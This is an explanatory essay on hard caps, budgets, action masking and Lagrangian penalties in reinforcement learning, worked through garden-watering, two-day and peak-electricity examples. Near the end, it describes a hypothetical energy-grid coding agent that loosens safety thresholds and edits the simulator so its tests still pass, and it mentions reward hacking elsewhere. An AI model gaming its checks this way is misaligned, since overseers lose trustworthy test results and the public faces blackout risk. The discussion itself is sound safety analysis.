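# Hard Limits on an AI Agent's Actions: What Budgets and Maximum Counts Guarantee in Reinforcement Learning

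## The concepts: actions, rewards and kinds of limit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Engineers who let such an agent control a machine, a medical device or a bank account often want to limit how much it can do. With a hard limit, the software around the agent blocks any action that would exceed the limit. The limit may be a number of interventions per day, a number of devices the agent may change at once, or a fixed budget that each action draws from. It is easy to prove that the agent will stay within the limit, but how useful the limit is depends on the effects of the permitted actions, which the proof does not cover.

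### A garden as a decision process

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. For example, a controller might water a vegetable garden over a summer of 100 days. Each morning it reads the *state* $s$, which consists of the soil moisture, the forecast and the date. It then picks an *action* $a$: do nothing, water briefly, or water at length. By the next morning the garden has moved to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. This *transition* is partly random because rain is uncertain. The controller also receives a *reward* $r(s,a)$, a single number, which here is the day's growth in grams. One summer is an *episode*. The *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts it to raise the expected sum of rewards over the episode.

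"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the garden got there. Anything in the past that still matters therefore has to be part of the state. (This becomes important once there is a budget to keep track of.)

Doing nothing counts as an action too. It is the null action, written $0$ below, and every other action is an intervention.

### Why an agent trained on reward may do too much

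The agent has no incentive to hold back in this set-up. If the reward counts grams of growth and subtracts nothing for water use, the controller gains by watering whenever that adds a gram. Restraint is also hard to learn. *Timing is Everything* (Mguni, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) notes that a standard agent chooses an action at every step, and discovers that the null action is best only through a computationally demanding search over the whole set of actions in every state. Meanwhile, acting adds costs, such as transaction fees, fuel, and the wear that eventually breaks machinery.

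The reward also leaves things out. Growth in grams, for example, does not include the neighbour's flooded cellar. The designer can add the cellar and other omissions, but probably not all of them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a reward that covers only some of the attributes a person cares about, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising it indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that most known cases of reward hacking, where an agent exploits a loophole in its objective, are benign, and that designers can typically repair the objective. Its concern is with very capable agents. Under the conditions it studies, random or simple behaviour is safe, and an agent needs skill to cause a catastrophe.

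An agent can't learn what an action does without trying it or something like it. A common way to explore is to act at random with some small probability. If that probability is one in ten and there are three actions, the garden controller waters at random about seven times in the summer, whatever the soil is like. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, observe that nearly all the theory of sequential decisions assumes that the agent can recover from any error, which makes it reasonable to try everything. Their model drops this assumption. The agent either abstains, for a reward of zero, or commits, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. When inputs vary widely enough, there are reward functions for which any learner that always commits on the first round has infinite expected regret (its shortfall against the best possible choices). If every input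 is far from anything familiar, even a cautious agent has no safe way to find out when committing would earn a positive reward, so it does best to abstain every time.

These last two papers seem to disagree about random behaviour, but I think mostly they have different machines in mind.

 

Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains software for an energy grid. Its random actions would do little, because it would need real competence just to get a change accepted. A random dose of a drug, however, goes straight into the patient. A cap on the number of interventions therefore helps more in the drug case, where it limits the number of random doses, than in the coding case, where a skilled agent may need only one action to do the damage.

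### Four kinds of limit

A **count limit** caps the interventions in an episode of $T$ steps. With $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, it reads

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbf{1}[a_t \neq 0] \le k .$$

With $k = 10$, the controller waters on at most ten mornings.

A **per-step limit** caps how many things the agent changes at once. Suppose the garden has $n = 4$ beds, each with its own valve, so that an action is a list of four settings $a_t^1, \dots, a_t^4$. The limit is

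$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a_t^i \neq 0] \le m \quad \text{for every } t .$$

With $m = 1$ the controller can open one valve each morning, which still allows 100 openings over the summer. The count limit doesn't restrict how many valves open each morning, so ten mornings with all four valves open add up to forty openings. What the designer counts as one action therefore matters a good deal. Other per-step rules cap the size of an action instead of the number of changes. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a maximum drug dose per step.

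A **budget** gives each action a cost $c(s,a)$, with $c(s,0) = 0$, and caps the total:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t, a_t) \le B .$$

In the garden, the budget could be a 200-litre rain barrel. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station without using more energy than its battery holds. A count limit is a budget in which every intervention uses one unit.

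Requiring an agent to use an exact total is different from setting a maximum. In *Learning When to Refine* (2026), a controller for a numerical solver makes 0, 1, 2 or 4 corrections at each step and must use its total exactly. Near the end of a run, such a rule can rule out making zero corrections and force the controller to act, which an "at most" limit never does.

Finally, a **state-dependent restriction** allows only some actions in each state:

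$$a_t \in \mathcal{A}(s_t) .$$

For instance, the controller may not water when the soil is already wet or when frost is forecast. This is the only one of the four kinds of limit that depends on the situation, and it requires the designer to know more, because they have to work out beforehand which actions are bad in which situations.

### The feasible set

To enforce a budget, the software keeps a running balance $b_t$. It starts at $b_0 = B$, and each action reduces it: $b_{t+1} = b_t - c(s_t, a_t)$. At every step the agent may choose only from the feasible set, which contains every action whose cost is no more than the remaining budget:

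$$\mathcal{F}(s, b) = \{\, a : c(s,a) \le b \,\} .$$

The null action uses no water, so it is always in the set of allowed actions. Suppose a brief watering takes 30 litres and a long one takes 80. With a full barrel, all three actions are allowed. Two long waterings leave 40 litres, which is too little for another long one. A brief watering then leaves 10 litres, and the controller can only do nothing. If six dry weeks follow, the beans die even though the controller never exceeded its limit.

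The limit holds because no permitted action uses more than the current balance. The balance starts at $B$, which is at least zero, and so never goes below zero. Total use is $B$ minus the final balance, so it is at most $B$. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (Mguni, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states this as a proposition for several budgets at once. The proof doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, so it also covers untrained policies and random exploratory actions, provided that, before the agent chooses, the software removes any action that would use more than the balance (action masking).

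It assumes that the software knows an action's cost before executing it and that doing nothing has zero cost. The second assumption fails when the cost comes from the world rather than from the agent's own actions. If the budget limited the litres of water in the neighbour's cellar, a storm could use it up while the controller did nothing. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) allows such costs, which may depend on the state the system lands in. In that setting, some states leave the agent with no admissible action.

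The agent also has to observe the balance. The best choice on a dry morning depends on whether the barrel holds 200 litres or 20, so a state that omits the balance no longer has the Markov property. Designers therefore add $b_t$ to what the agent observes, which is called state augmentation. The limit would hold without it, but the agent could not plan how to use the remaining water.

### How firm the promise is

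Write $C$ for the total cost of one run. "The agent stays within $B$" can then mean any of these:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le B, \qquad \Pr(C \le B) \ge 1 - \delta, \qquad \Pr(C \le B) = 1 .$$

The first holds on average over many runs, the second in all but a small fraction $\delta$ of them, and the third in every run (strictly, with probability one). *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sets out seven common formulations, which differ in which of these guarantees they give and in whether the limit applies to a total or to each step. Constrained Markov decision processes, the standard framework for safe reinforcement learning, usually use the average version, which is the weakest. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) puts it on the lowest of three safety levels, where the system only encourages the agent to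 respect the constraint.

An example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how weakly an average limit constrains a single run. At each step the agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends both. Under a hard limit of 5 units of damage, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right. Under an average limit of 5, the best policy goes left with probability $5/6$ at each step. Its damage averages 5 units, but about one run in three does more than 5 (the probability is $(5/6)^6$), and about one in seven does more than 10.

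The phrase "with high probability" also needs careful reading, because it can apply to different quantities. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy selected during learning keeps its *expected* cost within the limit. This guarantee covers each policy's average cost, and the paper states that single runs may still exceed the limit.

A limit on average cost also limits the probability of entering an unsafe state if the cost is 1 for each step spent in such a state. The chance of ever entering one is at most the expected number of steps spent there, so keeping that average below 0.01 keeps the chance below 1%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a probabilistic guarantee from a cumulative constraint in this way, and notes that the guarantee and the constraint are not equivalent. For example, an agent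 that has a 1% chance of entering an unsafe state, and then stays there for fifty steps, has an average cost of 0.5.

### What the promise is about

A guarantee can cover the actions the agent takes, the states it reaches, or the harm that results. Actions are by far the easiest to guarantee, because the software controls them and can count them without any model of the garden. States also depend on the weather. The 2025 paper by Mguni and colleagues makes the same distinction. Masking keeps the agent within its budget, but avoiding collisions or dangerously low blood sugar depends on future random transitions. For those, the paper adds an optional shield, a separate check that simulates a few steps ahead and rejects actions that seem to lead to a prohibited state. The shield is reliable only if its predictions are accurate. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier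 Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, but warns that the methods it covers need accurate models and make the agent conservative.

Measuring harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores an action by its outcome minus a multiple of its harm rate, which is measured against a reference action. The agent therefore trades harm against benefit, with no upper limit on harm.

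For the garden, the combinations look like this:

| | On average | With high probability | In every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actions taken** | Ten waterings a summer, averaged over many summers | At most ten waterings in 95 summers out of 100 | Never more than ten waterings |
| **States reached** | Two waterlogged days a summer, on average | No waterlogging in 95 summers out of 100 | The soil never becomes waterlogged |
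| **Harm done** | One plant a summer lost to watering, on average | No plant lost to watering in 95 summers out of 100 | Watering never kills a plant |

A hard count limit belongs in the top right corner. Getting from there to the bottom row requires a further assumption. If each watering can do at most $h$ damage, and the damage adds up, then $k$ waterings do at most $kh$ damage. Liaw and Plaut's model has no such $h$, so even a limit of one intervention would leave the possible loss unbounded. The bound $kh$ also doesn't include the beans that die because the controller has used up its waterings.

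Each of the eight cases that follow fits in this table, and the kind of limit it needs depends on the limit's purpose. That purpose may be safety, saving money, reducing wear on equipment or complying with a rule. The survey by Kushwaha and colleagues, for example, mentions drones that must stay below a certain altitude because of airspace regulations. If a drought order allows ten waterings, a controller that stops at ten has complied, even if the beans die. Wear on a valve probably tracks the number of openings closely enough that limiting the count mostly controls it. For a patient on insulin, the number of doses is a much poorer guide to whether the treatment did harm.

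## The same cap as a rule and as a price: a two-day example

Suppose an agent may intervene on each of two days. Each day, an intervention is independently worth 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the agent sees the value before it chooses. The designer wants at most one intervention in total. The software can enforce this as a hard limit, or the designer can charge the agent a price for each intervention without enforcing a limit. The agent intervenes once on average under both methods, but only the hard limit guarantees at most one intervention in every episode.

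### The cap as a rule

It is easiest to start from day two. An agent that still has its intervention should use it whatever the value, since even 1 is better than nothing. An unused intervention is therefore worth $(1+3)/2 = 2$ on average when day two begins. On day one the agent takes a 3, which is more than 2, and turns down a 1. Its average earnings are

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 3 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2 = 2.5 .$$

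Arlotto and Gurvich (2017), in *Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem*, study the general version, in which someone sees $n$ random values one at a time and may accept at most $k$ of them. With two values to come and one acceptance left, the best rule is to accept the first value only if it is at or above the mean, here 2. In the two-day example, even an agent that saw both days in advance would earn no more than 2.5 on average, because the rule already collects a 3 whenever there is one.

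### The cap as a price

Now remove the cap and subtract a price $\lambda$ from the reward at every intervention. An intervention worth $x$ brings the agent $x - \lambda$, so it intervenes whenever $x$ is greater than $\lambda$. At a price of 2 it takes every 3 and no 1. That makes one intervention per episode on average, and the agent earns 3.0 before the price. (The price exists only inside the training signal and nobody collects it, so the earnings before the price are the ones to compare.)

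Any other price between 1 and 3 gives the same behaviour. Below 1 the agent intervenes on both days, earns 4 and exceeds the cap every time. Above 3 it never intervenes and earns nothing. The four possible episodes, each with probability one quarter, go as follows:

| Values on days one and two | Hard cap: interventions | Hard cap: earned | Price of 2: interventions | Price of 2: earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
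| 3, 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 3, 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1** | **2.5** | **1** | **3.0** |

The two agents earn different amounts only when both days offer the same value. When both offer a 3, the capped agent can't take the second one, so it earns 3 less than the other agent. When both offer a 1, it uses its intervention anyway and earns 1 more. Each case happens a quarter of the time, so the capped agent earns $(3-1)/4 = 0.5$ less on average, but the cap guarantees that no episode has a second intervention.

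Whether the cap is the better choice depends on what a second intervention does. Suppose it causes some harm $H$ that the values leave out, while a single intervention causes none. The priced agent then achieves $3 - H/4$ on average and the capped agent achieves 2.5, so the cap is better when $H$ is greater than 2.

### Does the agent need to know how many interventions it has left?

Write $V(j)$ for what the agent expects to gain on day two if it has already intervened $j$ times. On day one, the priced agent compares intervening with waiting, and intervenes when

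$$x - \lambda + V(1) > V(0) .$$

Under a constant price, the agent has the same choices at the same price on day two whatever happened on day one. So $V(1) = V(0)$, the two terms cancel, and the condition reduces to $x > \lambda$. Showing the agent its remaining count therefore doesn't change its best choice. The same argument works backwards through an episode of any length, provided that an intervention doesn't change the values that come later.

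Under the cap, $V(0) = 2$ and $V(1) = 0$, so the agent intervenes on day one when $x > 2$. In effect, the cap sets a price of 2 on day one. On day two, the price is zero if the agent still has its intervention and infinite if it doesn't. No constant price can do this. A designer could instead make the count matter by charging only for the second intervention (here any charge above 3 would do). *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a similar approach by Sootla and colleagues, who set the reward to minus infinity once the agent is over budget.

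McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that policies which ignore past costs can do arbitrarily badly under a budget that must hold at all times. The reason is that such a policy has to be either too cautious or willing to risk a violation. If the agent in the example couldn't remember day one, and no software blocked a second intervention, it could guarantee the cap only by settling on one of the days in advance. It would then earn 2.0. (Masking solves this particular case without any memory, because with a cap of one the agent only ever has a choice while its one intervention is unused. With a cap of two or more, it usually needs the count.)

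### Constrained Markov decision processes and the Lagrange multiplier

A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with a cost $c(s,a)$ and a limit $B$ added. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, and $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected total cost. The standard problem is

$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le B .$$

A common way to solve it is to move the limit into the objective, with a weight $\lambda \ge 0$ called the Lagrange multiplier:

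$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda \,\bigl( J_C(\pi) - B \bigr) .$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda B$ is constant, so it doesn't affect the choice of policy. The agent therefore faces an ordinary problem with reward $r - \lambda c$, where $\lambda$ is the price per unit of cost. The method then looks for the price that minimizes the best achievable $L$.

In the two-day example, each intervention costs 1 and $B = 1$. The best achievable $L$ is $4 - \lambda$ for prices below 1, exactly 3 for prices from 1 to 3, and $\lambda$ for prices above 3. Its lowest value is 3, which is also the most that any policy can earn with one intervention *on average*. So the multiplier correctly solves the problem of limiting the average number of interventions to one, which is different from the problem of never intervening twice. The capped policy also averages exactly one intervention, so its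 $L$ is 2.5 at every price. Since some other policy always reaches at least 3, no constant price makes the capped policy the best one.

In practice the designer doesn't know the right price, and the training program adjusts it:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat C - B)\bigr),$$

where $\hat C$ is the average cost over recent episodes and $\eta$ is a step size. Starting from zero with $\eta = 0.3$, the price in the example rises by 0.3 a round while the agent intervenes every day. It reaches 1.2 after four rounds. From then on the average matches the limit, and the price stays where it is, apart from sampling noise. During those four rounds every episode has two interventions, and afterwards a quarter of them still do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a warning about the first of these problems: a policy may violate its constraints while the multiplier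 is still adapting, so nobody should mistake the method for a hard safety filter.

### An average against every run

Better training doesn't remove the remaining quarter. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that the update depends only on how far the average cost is from the limit. Two policies with the same average cost produce the same correction, however their costs are spread over episodes.

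They measured this spread on simulated robots that had to reach goals without entering hazards, with a budget of 25 units of cost per episode. On one task, Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm that tries to keep the expected cost within the limit at each update, had an average cost of 19, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139. Its return was only 2.9, while three other algorithms had returns of about 25 but exceeded the budget even on average. In simulated running tasks, several methods brought the average cost of the worst tenth below 25 without losing return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this works where episodes that are both safe and well rewarded are common. Single episodes can still exceed the limit, because it applies to the average of the worst tenth.

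Lowering the average limit can also fail badly. McMahan and Zhu show that a budget small enough to make every run comply can leave a policy that is arbitrarily worse than the best compliant one. The two-day example has a mild version of this problem when the average limit is lowered to 0.75 interventions. One optimal policy under this limit takes each 3 with probability $3/4$. It earns 2.25 and still intervenes twice in about 14% of episodes. Another takes the first 3 it sees and then stops, so it never intervenes twice, and it also earns 2.25. Both policies are optimal under the average limit, but they earn less than the 2.5 available under the hard cap.

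McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy under a hard budget is NP-hard in general, because the problem contains the knapsack problem of packing items with different weights and values into a bag of limited capacity. Average limits are easier to compute with, and standard methods such as linear programming can handle them. A count limit avoids most of this difficulty because the balance can only take the values $0, 1, \dots, k$, so the planner needs only $k+1$ copies of each state. Hard budgets do have the small advantage that some deterministic policy is always optimal, whereas average limits typically require the agent to randomise.

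### What certainty costs over a longer episode

Guaranteeing the limit lowers the average reward by 0.5 out of 3.0, which looks large partly because the example lasts only two days. If it lasts 100 days and allows 50 interventions, the priced agent still takes every 3 and earns 150 on average. The best capped agent takes every 3 while it has interventions left, and accepts a 1 only once it has as many interventions left as days. It earns about 146.0 on average, less than 3% below the priced agent. The priced agent now goes over the limit in 46% of episodes, up from 25%, although usually by only a few interventions.

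This fits a general result from Arlotto and Gurvich, who show that replacing the random values by their averages overstates what the capped problem can earn by at most order $\sqrt n$. Total earnings grow in proportion to $n$, so the relative loss shrinks as episodes get longer. They also show that the capped agent has to adapt as it goes. A rule with acceptance probabilities fixed in advance generally loses an amount that grows like $\sqrt n$, because it tends to accept too readily and run out of interventions early. If the designer keeps the constant price and stops the agent at its fiftieth intervention, the agent earns about 144.0. It sometimes finishes with interventions unused, having turned down 1s it could have accepted without giving up anything else.

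Prices can still be useful inside a hard limit. In a restless bandit, a planner chooses which $M$ of several changing projects to work on at each step. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2026) recounts how the mathematician Peter Whittle relaxed this per-step limit to $M$ projects on average and attached a multiplier. The best value in the relaxed problem is an upper bound on the best value in the original, just as 3.0 is an upper bound on 2.5 in the two-day example. In suitable cases, the relaxed problem also gives each project a critical price. Working on the project is optimal below that price, and leaving it alone is optimal above it. *Threshold-indexability of restless bandits with real interval state spaces* (2026) explains that the planner then works on the projects with the highest critical prices, up to the hard limit. The prices only rank the projects, so the limit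 holds at every step even if the prices are wrong.

### Problems that no fixed price solves

An average limit of 1 is convenient in the two-day example because any price between 1 and 3 gives that average. No range of prices gives an average of 1.5, since any price below 1 gives 2. At a price of exactly 1, the agent is indifferent to every intervention worth 1, so policies with averages anywhere from 1 to 2 are tied, and the price doesn't select among them.

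*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) builds its argument on a similar case. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and otherwise as much time as possible at base. The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability, so that the agent spends a third of its time in each place.

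We can try to obtain this policy from a weighted reward that gives 1 for each step at base and $\lambda_1$ or $\lambda_2$ for each step in the first or second region. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at base, the most the layout allows, so it can't spend a third of its time in each region. If $\lambda_1$ is above 1 and greater than $\lambda_2$, the agent stays in the first region for good, and likewise for the second. If both weights are exactly 1, every place gives the same reward, so every policy is optimal and the agent has no reason to choose the right one.

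This happens even though the multiplier method finds the correct optimal *value*, in this problem and in constrained Markov decision processes generally. The hard part is recovering the *policy*, so Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the multipliers to what the agent observes and keep updating them while it runs. The weight of a neglected region rises until the agent goes there. The multiplier therefore records how far behind the agent is, much like the balance in a hard budget. Unlike a hard budget, this method guarantees only that the long-run average meets the requirement with probability one, so the agent can fall short over any particular stretch of time.

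Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make a broader case against fixed penalties in deep learning in *Position*. One of their examples is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The answer is $x = \arcsin \epsilon$. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$, whose lowest point is always at one end of the range. For $c$ below 1 it is at $\pi/2$, which breaks the limit, and for $c$ above 1 it is at 0, which is stricter than necessary. This is worse than the monitoring problem, where the right answer was at least among the ties, and closer to the two-day example, where the capped policy is not optimal at any price.

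They also argue that tuning penalties takes a lot of computation. To train a network in which half the parameters are zero, a search over penalty coefficients needed seven complete training runs. In a classification task with a target of 70% for one average probability, none of 20 coefficients came within a percentage point of the target, while an adjustable multiplier did so for 15 of 20 step sizes. They concede that a finer search might well have found a working coefficient. Finally, they argue that stated limits make designers more accountable, because raising a limit visibly relaxes a requirement, while lowering a penalty coefficient has the same effect but can pass for routine tuning.

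This argument supports constraints, but not necessarily hard caps. Ramirez and colleagues use the adjustable multiplier as their example, which in reinforcement learning normally means an average limit. They do recommend enforcing a requirement directly where the problem's structure allows it, and a count limit is simple enough for that.

### The case for penalties

A penalty is much simpler to add. The designer subtracts a number from the reward and trains the agent with the same algorithm. Ramirez and colleagues accept that this is often adequate, and that a penalty is the more natural choice for a preference with no clear threshold. For example, nobody may be able to explain why a valve should open ten times a summer but not eleven.

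Sometimes the price also matches the value of what an intervention uses. If each intervention uses fuel worth 2 units, the priced agent averages $3.0 - 2 = 1.0$ after subtracting fuel. The capped agent averages $2.5 - 2 = 0.5$, partly because it sometimes uses that fuel on an intervention worth only 1. Charging the capped agent for fuel as well stops it from doing this and raises its average to 0.75. The remaining gap of 0.25 comes from second interventions that would have been worth their fuel but that the cap forbids.

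Suppose one of those second interventions is occasionally worth 100. An agent that has used up its cap can't make it, whereas an agent under the price accepts the penalty of 2 and intervenes. A designer can add an emergency override to the cap, but then the limit is no longer hard, and its value depends on how reliably the agent, or whoever holds the override, recognises an emergency.

Finally, a penalty doesn't require a list of feasible actions. Unlike masking, it can be applied after the cost is measured, which helps when the cost depends on the weather or on what other people do.

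### When the reward itself is wrong

So far the values of 1 and 3 have been accurate. Suppose instead that each intervention the reward values at 3 really does 3 units of harm, while the 1s are still accurate. The priced agent now does 3.0 units of net harm per episode on average, and 6 in the worst case. The capped agent does 2.0 on average and never more than 3. The cap limits the damage without anyone having to know about the mistake.

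The cap hasn't made the agent choose well, though. An agent that intervenes once, on a day picked at random, does 1.0 unit of harm on average. The capped agent also intervenes once but does twice as much harm, because it saves its intervention for the highest measured reward, which is where the measurement is wrong.

Marklund and colleagues study this kind of failure in a much more general model. The designer has a true reward $r^*$ over outcomes, and the agent knows its environment and maximises a proxy $\hat r$. Their first theorem concerns how much information about $r^*$ the proxy must contain for the agent's average true reward to reach a safety threshold $V^\dagger$:

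$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p} \; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger) \,\|\, \mathrm{Bern}(v)\bigr) .$$

The left side is the information in bits. On the right, each outcome has a probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over possible environments, and $p$ is the largest of these probabilities. The number $v$ is roughly the true reward that results when a capable agent pursues an unrelated objective (the mean plus half a standard deviation). The function $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how different two coins are, one landing heads with probability $V^\dagger$ and the other with probability $v$. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $v = 0.01$ and $p$ equal to one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for a realistic coding agent. Specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes,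 and this is multiplied by millions or billions of outcomes because any given one is unlikely to be attainable.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about a similar one. These rewards are also independent of what the agent can attain. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment and never corrects it. A second theorem relaxes the independence by sorting outcomes into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same reward, but rewards are still independent across groups. Real preferences are much more regular, so the result is better evidence that a fixed objective can be very hard to make safe than it is for any particular number of bits.

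Marklund and colleagues then prove that limiting the agent's capability can help. However little information a proxy is allowed to carry, there is some proxy and some degree of limitation with which the agent does better than the best uninformed policy, one chosen without knowledge of the environment or the true reward. The proof requires that policies tied for best without that knowledge sometimes differ in how well they actually perform. The theorem doesn't show how to find a suitable limit.

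Their limit on capability is not a count limit. The agent chooses a probability distribution $P$ over policies to maximise

$$\lambda \cdot (\text{expected proxy reward}) \;-\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0),$$

where $P_0$ spreads its probability evenly over the best uninformed policies. Here $\lambda$ multiplies the reward, so a small $\lambda$ means a tight limit. The second term is a penalty for moving away from uninformed behaviour. It is a soft limit, and it restricts how selectively the agent can choose its policy, whatever number of actions that policy involves.

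Their energy-grid coding agent shows how much the two kinds of limit differ. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout and could take as few as two code changes.

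## Three shut-offs a day: managing peak electricity load

In this example, a company must pay its electricity supplier a large charge whenever its load goes above a threshold. It can reduce the load by switching off the air conditioning, but by law it may do so only three times a day. Finding good moments for three interventions among 96 opportunities is much harder than the two-day example, where the agent only had to decide whether to save its one intervention.

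In 2025, a team of operations researchers simulated such a company and trained an agent to choose the moments. Each episode is one day of 96 quarter-hours, and in each quarter-hour the agent either leaves the air conditioning on or switches it off. The agent observes the state

$$s_t = (c_{t-1},\; \hat c_t,\; n),$$

where $c_{t-1}$ is the load in the last quarter-hour, $\hat c_t$ is a forecast for the next one, and $n$ is the number of shut-offs left. The forecast equals the true load plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$.

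The agent's only reward comes at the end of the day and depends on $c^*$, the highest load over all quarter-hours in which the air conditioning was on. The reward is $+1$ if $c^*$ is below 1.24 and $-1$ otherwise. To earn $+1$, the agent has to switch off the air conditioning in every quarter-hour when the load would otherwise reach 1.24. With only three shut-offs, it cannot do this on a day with four or more such quarter-hours.

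### How masking works

A neural network usually produces one number per action, called a logit. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$\pi(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}} .$$

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions whose logits are all 1, so each has probability 0.25. If the third action is not allowed, the software replaces its logit with minus infinity, or in practice a number like $-10^8$, before applying softmax. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, the third action gets probability zero and the other three get one third each.

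The mask also has to be in place when the agent learns. A policy-gradient method makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Suppose the agent picks the first action and earns a reward of 1. The gradient, which gives the direction of change for the four logits, is

$$(0.75,\,-0.25,\,-0.25,\,-0.25) \;\text{ without the mask,} \qquad (0.67,\,-0.33,\,0,\,-0.33) \;\text{ with it.}$$

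The zero means that the agent learns nothing about the forbidden action from this step. Huang and Ontañón prove that the second gradient is the correct one for the masked policy. The standard theorem applies because the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. When they used the mask to choose actions but not to compute gradients, the policy changed far more at each update. Their test was a small strategy game in which workers harvest resources. On the largest map they tested, this agent took 49% of its training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for the agent trained with the correct gradient.

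For the air conditioning, a mask can enforce the legal cap by removing the shut-off once $n$ reaches zero. The researchers also tested a mask based on the forecast, which allows a shut-off only if

$$\hat c_t \ge \theta .$$

Leaving the air conditioning on is always allowed. When the mask removes the shut-off, this action has probability 1 whatever the logits are, so the gradient is zero. The agent therefore learns only from the quarter-hours when both actions were allowed.

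*VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains language models to pick chess moves from a list, makes the mask part of the state in a general decision process. Each action can change the mask, as the third shut-off does here. An action outside the mask incurs a fixed penalty and ends the run. Any finite penalty only discourages such actions. If the penalty grows without limit, the best policy never takes them, as with a hard mask, but an untrained policy still would.

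### Results with and without the forecast mask

The researchers trained one policy for each combination of threshold $\theta$ and forecast error $\sigma$, for a million steps or about 10,400 simulated days. They then tested each policy on 100 days. The share of days on which it kept the load below 1.24 was:

| Forecast error $\sigma$ | Cap alone, or $\theta$ up to 0.60 | $\theta = 0.80$ | $\theta = 1.00$ | $\theta = 1.20$ |
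|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 46% | 74% | 85% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 23% | 31% | 61% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 17% | 23% | 48% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 34% |

With only the legal cap, the agent failed every day, even with perfect forecasts, though it always complied with the law. As in the garden example, the cap guarantees that the agent's actions stay within the limit in every run, but the company still pays the charge.

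Each cell is based on a single policy, so some of the smaller differences may be luck, but the overall pattern is clear. Three shut-offs were enough for this load curve, since success on it reached 100% once the forecast mask was in place.

### Why the agent wasted its shut-offs

The likely explanation is that the agent almost never had a shut-off left when one would have helped. An untrained policy chooses both actions with about the same probability, so it uses up its three shut-offs in six quarter-hours on average, an hour and a half into the day.

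Suppose the load reaches 1.24 only once, in the 25th quarter-hour. An agent that switches off half the time whenever it can will switch off in that quarter-hour on about one day in 110,000, and the whole training run is less than a tenth that long. If every day ends with a reward of $-1$, the agent has no evidence that any choice is better than another. The researchers used proximal policy optimization, a common policy-gradient method that can include a bonus for varied behaviour. They set the bonus to zero, but it probably wouldn't have helped, since switching off half the time is already as varied as two actions allow.

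An agent that started out less inclined to act would do much better. If it switched off with probability $1/32$, or three times a day on average, it would catch the same peak on about one day in 33. This calculation covers only one imagined peak, but it suggests that the problem lies more in how the agent explores than in the cap.

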